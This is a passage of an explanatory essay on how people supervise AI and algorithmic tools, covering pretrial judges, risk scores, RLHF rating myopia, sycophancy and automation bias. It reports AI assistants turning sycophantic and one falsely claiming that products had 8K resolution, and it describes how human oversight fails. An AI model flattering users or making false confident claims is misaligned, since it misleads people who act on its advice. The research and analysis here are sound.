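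Most of the difference arose between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the reform, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants had changed their habits less. In a made-up example, two judges both let 30% of eligible defendants avoid money bail, regardless of race. After the reform, one of them, who sees 95 white defendants and 5 Black ones, raises her rate to 50%. The other, who sees 50 of each, raises hers to 35%. Across the two courts, about 45% of white defendants now avoid money bail, compared with 36% of Black defendants, although neither judge treats the races differently.

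De-Arteaga and colleagues report that an earlier version of Albright's paper also found that the same judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. In New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the release decisions themselves, after accounting for differences in misconduct risk. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, the use of race as a stand-in for risk.

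The same judge can also be inconsistent over time. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Losing trust after a mistake

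Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In a review of this research, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people may prefer human judgment even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. People are more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over its output, and they will knowingly give up some accuracy to get that control.

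De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most studies of algorithm aversion involve forecasts, such as how well a student will do or whether a defendant will reoffend. Research on automation bias has concentrated on diagnosis, where the task is to identify something that is already true. The difference makes sense, because even a perfect forecaster will often seem wrong. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that each of a hundred defendants has a 15% risk of misconduct. If a judge releases them all, about 15 will commit it. A judge who counts each of these cases as an error by the tool will lose faith in it, even though its estimates were correct.

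It's harder to tell how much aversion there is in the field. Judges do ignore a lot of advice. In New York, a pretrial tool recommended unconditional release for 88% of defendants between 2021 and 2023, according to the Pretrial Justice Institute (2025), but judges followed that recommendation in only 30% of violent felony cases and 51% of nonviolent ones. In Kentucky, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations, and the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* puts the actual rise at 4 points. But judges may have disagreed with the tools from the start or worried about being blamed if someone they released committed a crime. To show aversion, researchers would need to see judges follow a tool until it made a visible mistake and then stop.

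Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County seem to have used their risk-scoring tool selectively rather than distrusting it in general. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases with the highest recalculated scores, up from 58%, while the overall share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones.

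### Biases inside the machine

If a machine learns from a supervisor's decisions, her bias can remain in it after she leaves. The Allegheny tool was trained to predict whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would call the hotline about the child again, both of which depend on people's judgment. If neighbours and teachers are quicker to report poor families, for example, a tool that predicts reports accurately will overstate how much danger those children are in. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* warns that caseworkers' impressions of a family's risk vary widely and are influenced by the race and gender of both the worker and the family. Chatbots can learn a different bias from human raters who reward pleasing answers.

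Corrections can do the same. In the joint-accuracy table, software that is 90% accurate alone is only 87% accurate when paired with the overconfident doctor. If the hospital retrains the software on her final diagnoses, 130 of every thousand examples will be wrong, 30 more than if it had used the software's own answers, and the errors will reflect her habits.

Bias in defaults is less obvious, because a recommendation looks like a technical output even though somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. In Kentucky, the legislature decided, and its choice had a large effect even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright estimated that the recommendation alone made judges 50% more likely to waive money bail in borderline cases (30–40% in a later version of her paper). She attributes this to judges being able to share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. A default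 set too harshly could presumably spread to judges' decisions in the same way.

Laws often rely on a human overseer to catch bias in an AI system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this idea with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from one of two AI systems, one programmed to be fair and the other a generic system that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight didn't prevent the generic system's discrimination.

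The EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study, adds that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it. It had earlier reported (EU Policy Lab, 2024) that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The two findings are compatible, since people can ignore good and bad advice equally often. Overseers let the discriminatory system's bias through when they followed it, and their own bias could affect decisions when they ignored the fair system.

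It may be unreasonable to expect an overseer who sees one case at a time to catch discrimination. A bank can reject a woman's loan application for good reasons, and discrimination may only become visible when someone compares hundreds of similar applications from men and women. Without that comparison, even a fair-minded overseer has little basis for deciding which recommendations to override.

### How bias can grow in a loop

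So far, the machine has only passed on people's biases. It can also make them stronger. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people looked at groups of faces and judged whether they were more happy or more sad on average. The experiment had three steps:

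1. The first participants showed a slight bias towards answering "sad".
2. The researchers trained an AI system on these answers, and its bias towards "sad" was stronger than theirs.
3. New participants did the task with the AI's answers in view, and their own judgments became more biased.

The second step can happen even though the system had only the participants' answers to learn from, because training that rewards accuracy can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose people call an ambiguous group of faces "sad" 53% of the time, and nothing in the pictures predicts which answer they will give. A system that copied their 53–47 split at random would match their answers about 50% of the time. Always answering "sad" would match 53% of the time, so training for accuracy favours that. Real systems usually have some useful clues, so they won't give the same answer every time, but the less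 informative the pictures are, the more strongly training favours the more common answer.

If new users see the system's answer and switch to it in a fifth of the cases they would have called "happy", they will answer "sad" about 62% of the time. If the next system is then trained on their answers, it will start from a bias of 62% instead of 53%.

Glickman and Sharot found that bias grew significantly more when people interacted with AI than when they interacted with each other. People's expectations of AI seem to be part of the reason. The Debrief reports that participants were less likely to be influenced when the researchers told them that the answers came from another person, and the researchers think people have come to expect AI to be more accurate. Participants were also often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them. Dohnány and colleagues propose, on theoretical grounds, that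 a chatbot and a single vulnerable user can reinforce each other's beliefs in a similar loop.

These experiments support part of Bryant's warning. He writes that social biases and racial stereotypes "easily infect" AI, and he expects human-dominated systems to spread people's biases further than people could alone. The face experiment shows how a bias can spread this way and even grow. But the same research found that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgment.

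The field evidence is mixed as well. In Kentucky, a racial gap opened up after the recommendations were introduced, as Bryant might have predicted, but mainly because some judges followed them more than others. In Allegheny County, racial differences in investigation rates narrowed slightly after the tool was adopted. The hiring test lengthened workers' stays overall, even though recruiters made exceptions to it. Locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above the average lost more than half of that benefit but still did better than before the test. This shows that recruiters' biases limited the technology's benefit, not that the technology made those biases worse.

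One reason for the difference may be that the face classifier learned from people's opinions, so it had no way to correct them, while the hiring test was based on how workers actually performed. A recruiter's opinion of an applicant can't change that performance. But recruiters' biases can still affect the test, because a firm only has performance data on the people somebody chose to hire.

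## How does short-sighted judgment distort it?

A supervisor who favours no group over another can still distort a system by judging it only on its immediate results. Suppose a hospital gives patients a chatbot for medical advice and asks them to rate each answer as soon as they have read it. A doctor then adjusts the chatbot to raise its ratings. Because the patients rate the advice before they know whether it works, the doctor's adjustments will tend to make the chatbot more reassuring, whether or not they make it more accurate.

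Bryant finds short-sightedness, or myopia, at two stages of problem-solving. People may look at too little of a problem, and so work on a simplified version of it, or they may consider too few solutions. He doesn't think this is always a mistake, since narrow habits suit stable, recurring problems. Artificial agents tend to err the other way, by gathering and computing more than a task needs. He warns about combining these tendencies, so that a machine searches very thoroughly for the best solution to a problem that people have made too simple. The hospital's chatbot is an example, because its problem has been simplified from finding answers that help patients to finding the answers they like best.

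### How learning makes people short-sighted

In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) argue that organisations become short-sighted through the same processes that make them good at learning. Organisations simplify their experience, for instance by splitting into departments that can each see the effects of their own changes, and they specialise in what they already do well. Both habits improve average performance but also lead organisations to overlook the long run, the larger picture and failures.

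Short-sighted judgment harms long-run results because people keep practising what already works, and their other abilities decay. Ford became so efficient at making the Model T that it had to shut its factory for a long time to switch to the Model A. Short-sighted judgment also harms the system as a whole, because a change that helps one part can damage the rest. For example, a marketing department and a production department may each test their own ideas and ignore the effects on each other.

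Failures are easy to overlook because competent people rarely fail. Organisations also promote people with a record of success, some of whom were lucky. Levinthal and March suggest that experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers overconfident, since hardly any of them ever see a disaster. If the chance of a serious failure is 10% each year, about 59% of supervisors who serve for five years will never see one.

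Short-sightedness needs a different check from prejudice. A hospital could expose a prejudiced doctor by comparing results for men and women, but that comparison would miss a doctor who gives all patients equally soothing and equally poor advice. To find that problem, the hospital would have to follow up with patients later.

### Training on human ratings

Chatbot developers face the hospital's problem on a much larger scale. They start with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its classic form has three steps:

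1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, usually as soon as they have read them.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A standard reward model assumes that people's choices depend on the difference between the two scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

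P(people prefer answer 1) = 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

If 80% of people prefer answer 1, its score is about 1.4 higher than the other answer's. The score reflects how often people like an answer but not why. Training can also make the assistant give the popular kind of answer far more than 80% of the time, much as the face classifier exaggerated the bias of the people it learned from.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* why ratings can go wrong when the value of an answer depends on what the person does next. A rater has to predict how things will turn out, and the answer she has just read influences her prediction. The assistant can therefore get a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once it is the target.

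Liang and colleagues score a customer's utility as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs. If the product has the feature, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution. A $1,000 set has it. The listing for a $600 set doesn't give the resolution, and there is a 30% chance that the set is 8K. One answer is a confident claim that the $600 set is 8K, and the other is that only the $1,000 set definitely is. She buys the $600 set if she gets the first answer and the $1,000 set if she gets the second. The ratings in the table are invented, on a scale from 1 to 5.

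| | Confident answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating on the spot** | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| **Expected utility** | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.40 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 |
| **Average rating after delivery** | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 | 4.0 |

Training on the first set of ratings would favour the confident answer, even though customers would do better on average by buying nothing than by following it. This can happen even when raters are careful, because nothing in the confident answer shows that it is a guess.

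### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users or agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

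OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It had also made changes to improve the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

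The tests before launch had much the same weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users in an A/B test (a trial of a new version alongside the old one) seemed to like it. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because, much like the new reward signal, it relied on whether users liked the answers at the time.

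OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began fully withdrawing the update the next day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new version before launch.

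But ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive training stages in several model families. Base models already tended to accept the user's framing of a problem, before anyone had rated their answers. In every family, models began to validate the user much more during supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers instead of ratings. The people or models that write those examples may also favour a supportive tone.

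### Rating advice after the outcome

Liang and colleagues propose asking for ratings after people know how the advice turned out. Letting people suffer the real consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so their method simulates them. A language model plays a customer who reads the assistant's answer and decides what to buy. She rates the answer only after the simulation shows whether the product meets her needs. Even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making false promises, because the simulator doesn't base the outcome on what the assistant said.

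The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. A larger model simulated both the customers and the outcomes. When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while utility fell, eventually below zero in the main shopping test. In one case, the assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when none did. When training used hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and utility rose.

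They then had 200 people use one of two shopping assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Participants chose which questions to ask, read answers that the assistants had generated in advance and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

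| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before the outcome (1–5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after the outcome (1–5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **Average utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome. A company that compared them by immediate ratings would therefore have had no reason to choose the one that served its customers better.

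Shopping is an easy case for hindsight, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and participants found out within minutes. Advice about a career or a chronic illness may take years to prove right or wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. If a simulator contains no information about a drug's late side effects, hindsight ratings based on it won't reflect them.

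### Flattering advice

Hindsight ratings also leave out people who are affected by advice but never rate it. This matters most when users ask for advice about a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

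Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where forum readers had judged their side wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. Those whose AI endorsed their actions rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those whose AI criticised them, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

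Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was 13% higher. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward advice that makes quarrels harder to mend. Hindsight might not correct this, because a person who remains convinced she was right could still be pleased with the advice a month later. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't noticeably reduce its effect on their judgment.

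The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral reply, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflicts. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation, which doesn't establish that people go on to depend on flattering AI.

### Sycophancy in newer models

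Measurements from 2026 suggest that sycophancy is falling, though the amount depends heavily on the test. Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual objections, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests for social forms of sycophancy such as validation.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was twice as high when users pushed back against Claude's answers as when they didn't.

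Anthropic used these patterns to write training scenarios about relationships. It had a separate copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles instead of asking users what they liked. To test the result, it had models continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much of the drop came from the new scenarios, because much else changed between the two models.

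*FIGS* (2026) tests for sycophancy over several turns of conversation and checks whether models give validation when the user deserves it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 53.8% of the sycophancy cases, and its newer GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 9%, which comes from everyday conversations instead of test cases. As in Anthropic's data, pressure from the user was a common cause of failure.

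A prompt geared towards factual answers cut the sycophancy failure rates to 7.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But the rate at which the models withheld deserved validation rose from 0.9% for both to 25.5% for Sol and 15.5% for Astra. If the two kinds of failure are equally bad, the prompt makes GPT-6 Astra worse overall once users deserve validation in more than about 62% of conversations. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because with another prompt GPT-6 Astra failed only 8.2% of the sycophancy cases and none of the validation cases. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gives a similar caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

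### When slow judgment protects

People's slowness to update their beliefs can be useful, though Bryant worries that it stops them keeping pace with artificial agents. If everyone in an organisation conforms at once, it has nobody left to learn from. Levinthal and March point out that new members get ahead by quickly adopting the organisation's established beliefs, but those beliefs improve only when the organisation learns from people who depart from them in useful ways.

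OpenAI's expert testers judged the GPT-4o update by their own sense of how the model should behave and noticed something that the A/B test had missed. One case can't show that such hunches are usually right, though, because companies rarely report launches that felt slightly off and turned out fine.

A supervisor who waits is also less likely to overreact to chance. If diagnostic software is 90% accurate and a hospital checks a hundred scans a week, it will get between about 84 and 96 right in most weeks. A doctor who changed the rules after every bad week would mostly be responding to luck. After a thousand scans, the likely range narrows to about 88–92%, so a real change is easier to recognise.

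Slow judgment is therefore most valuable before a launch, when delay does little harm and early results are noisy or leave out something the supervisor knows. It is much less valuable once a clear problem is causing harm. If a new scanner cuts the software's accuracy from 90% to 70%, a hundred scans are enough to reveal the drop, and every hundred after that will contain about 20 extra errors.

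## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Somebody can discover from a hundred scans that diagnostic software has become less accurate, but only by checking its answers. Bryant fears that people will lose the habit of checking when technology does most of the supervising. Even a conscientious, skeptical doctor can stop, because in her experience checking has nearly always turned out to be unnecessary.

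### How checking fades

Suppose the software is right 99% of the time, and a doctor at first reads every scan carefully before she accepts the software's answer. A careful reading takes her two minutes and catches 60% of the software's errors. She will find an error about once in every 167 scans, after more than five hours of checking. Her other checks change nothing, or occasionally lead her to overturn a right answer. Meanwhile, patients are waiting, and she can see the results of the time she spends with them. So she starts to skim the scans that look routine.

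From then on, her experience misleads her, because an error she misses looks just like a right answer. If she reads only one scan in five carefully and catches nothing in the rest, she will find an error about once in 833 scans. The software hasn't changed, but it will seem to make a fifth as many mistakes as before. She will see even less reason to check, and will probably be thinking about something else when it next makes a mistake.

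Prompt feedback could interrupt this cycle, but a doctor who misses a fracture may not find out for weeks, or ever, if the patient goes to another hospital. A programmer who approves one harmless request after another from a coding agent is in much the same position. Lack of time makes this worse. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may accept a language model's output without checking it when a task demands more thought than they can spare.

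### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met this problem before modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer handled normal operation and a person had to step in when something went wrong. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to automate the operator away, but leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs get harder as the system gets better.

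Watching a reliable machine is hard because so little happens. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a rarely changing display for only about half an hour. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

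Taking over from an automatic system is hard because the operator has to do it suddenly. In plants run by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching has no such preparation, may be out of practice, and takes over just when the process is behaving strangely. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

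Bainbridge's most troubling point is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the company has already found human judgment inadequate for those decisions, so it's unclear what standard the operator should apply. She called this "an impossible task". A doctor who can read the same scan as the software is better able to check it, but this advantage shrinks as the software becomes more accurate than she is.

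### Complacency in the laboratory

Bainbridge argued from examples and earlier research. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested the idea directly. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

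After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at catching the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it changed. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so a consistent machine may make people less attentive even when it doesn't perform well. When monitoring was the only task, however, participants caught failures very efficiently, and whether reliability was constant made no difference. They were evidently able to spot the failures, but when they had other tasks, they turned their attention to steering and fuel. The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's claim about what happens after half an hour of watching.

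*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. On the monitoring task, people did better without it. Those who had it sometimes missed events it didn't point out (errors of omission), and sometimes followed its recommendations even when these contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always correct (errors of commission). *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 commentary on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that automated cues make people less likely to make the effort to look for other information.

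Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the two lines of research together and treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one, affects experts as well as novices, and doesn't go away with simple practice. On this account, a doctor can miss the software's errors without believing it is infallible, because she may look elsewhere or look at the scan without taking it in, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs.

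Inattention doesn't explain every error of commission, though, because some people see the contrary evidence and still follow the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says people follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgment is better than their own. Pointing out the evidence might help people who overlooked it, but would do little for those who trust the system's judgment over their own.

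### How often professionals follow faulty AI

Few studies record what each professional concluded alone, and without that record researchers cannot count the correct judgments that professionals abandon after seeing wrong advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology specialists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, a specialist who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's.

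The 7% figure understates how often specialists abandoned a correct judgment when the AI was wrong, because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the specialist was wrong from the start. But some specialists might have changed their minds anyway, and nobody repeated the task without AI to test this. Correct advice led specialists to fix 29 wrong answers, fewer than the 38 correct answers they abandoned after wrong advice. Yet their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. The AI was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

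Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven of them read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

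| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Only part of the drop comes from radiologists giving up correct judgments. Correct suggestions presumably helped some of them reach answers they wouldn't have reached alone, and they lost that help when the suggestion was wrong. Even so, very experienced radiologists were right four times in five with correct suggestions and less than half the time with incorrect ones.

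Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, and all could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

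Doctors with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed advice did so in 76.1%. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI and did not record doctors' initial judgments. But if the planted errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, accuracy in the three with errors must have been about 62%. On that assumption, the errors led doctors to miss nearly a third of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

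A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 with 72 doctors and again planted errors in half the cases. Doctors who saw warnings about doubtful answers scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't. Some of the mistakes were therefore avoidable, but the warnings came from other AI models, so they gave the doctors a second opinion as well as a reason to look again.

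These errors also affect patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

### Cognitive surrender

The pathologists had formed a view before they saw the AI's answer, but many people who use a chatbot never form one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish this from using a tool for part of a task while still thinking about the result, as people do with a calculator.

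In three experiments with 1,372 people, researchers used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random. In one version of the third experiment, participants also earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

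| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Wrong advice followed, if consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| **Experiment 3, no pay or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| **Experiment 3, pay and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave didn't record participants' first judgments, but their figures allow an estimate of how many correct answers participants lost by consulting a wrong AI. In the first experiment, the AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on the puzzles it got wrong, although participants consulted it on only 53% of them. If the AI had no effect when it wasn't consulted, and if the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, those who consulted it lost about six in ten of the correct answers they would have given alone.

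Participants could tell right advice from wrong to some extent. In the first experiment, those who consulted the AI overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.8. By the break-even condition for joint accuracy, such supervisors can improve on a machine only if it is right less than about 73% of the time. With pay and feedback, the ratio rose to 5.4 and the limit to about 84%. The true limits are lower, because people who rejected a wrong answer sometimes replaced it with another wrong one.

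Access to the AI also made people more confident, and people who feel sure have little reason to check. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without it, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received wrong advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know the answer, even when they had a financial reason to be accurate.

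In most of these experiments, the machine was wrong much more often than one that people come to trust through long use, because a more reliable machine would have made too few errors to study. The 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed 264 cases, so an AI that was wrong 1% of the time would have given them fewer than three errors to catch. The experiments on "I don't know" used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, and the researchers say it remains untested whether AI that is usually right has as strong an effect. People may well follow a larger share of a more reliable machine's errors, though it will also make fewer of them.

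The experiments were also too short to show whether anyone had developed the settled habit that Bryant calls digital docility. Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has accumulated since their January 2025 report, but they note that long-term evidence is lacking and access to data on real-world use is limited.

### What makes people check more or less

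Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI's figure led them to change a correct judgment to a wrong one 19 times in 280, both with and without the countdown. But with the countdown, those wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19, and the pathologists moved closer to the AI's figure in general.

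In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice about as often as those with unlimited time (72% and 75%). But across the three experiments, time pressure reduced the share of wrong answers that people rejected and corrected by about 12 percentage points, to 6%. People in a hurry can still suspect an error, but they may not have time to find the right answer.

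The effort of correcting a mistake also matters. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably. In medicine, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

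Experience offers some protection, as the mammogram results show. More experienced pathologists also gave the AI's estimates less weight. Novices can still have good reason to rely on AI more, because they often have more to gain from it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. But inexperienced doctors are also less able to recognise the suggestions they should reject.

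The effect of accountability is less clear. Bengio and colleagues list it, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that seem to change the strength of automation bias. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode wrong advice about twice as often when they received pay and feedback, but the experiment combined the two, so we can't tell which mattered. Outside the laboratory, accountability may even encourage deference. Kentucky's judges could share the blame for a bad release if they had followed the official recommendation, and a doctor may find it easier to defend a mistake that the software also made.

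Familiarity with AI doesn't have a simple effect either. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national-security context, as part of a survey experiment. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short course could therefore make complete beginners more prone to the bias if it raised their confidence before it improved their judgment. The trial in Pakistan can't settle this, because every doctor in it had taken the course, but it does show that doctors could still be prone to the bias after 20 hours of training.

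### When is it sensible not to check?

Nobody can check everything, and a person who tried would lose most of the benefit of having a machine. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. A check is worth making if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *h*,

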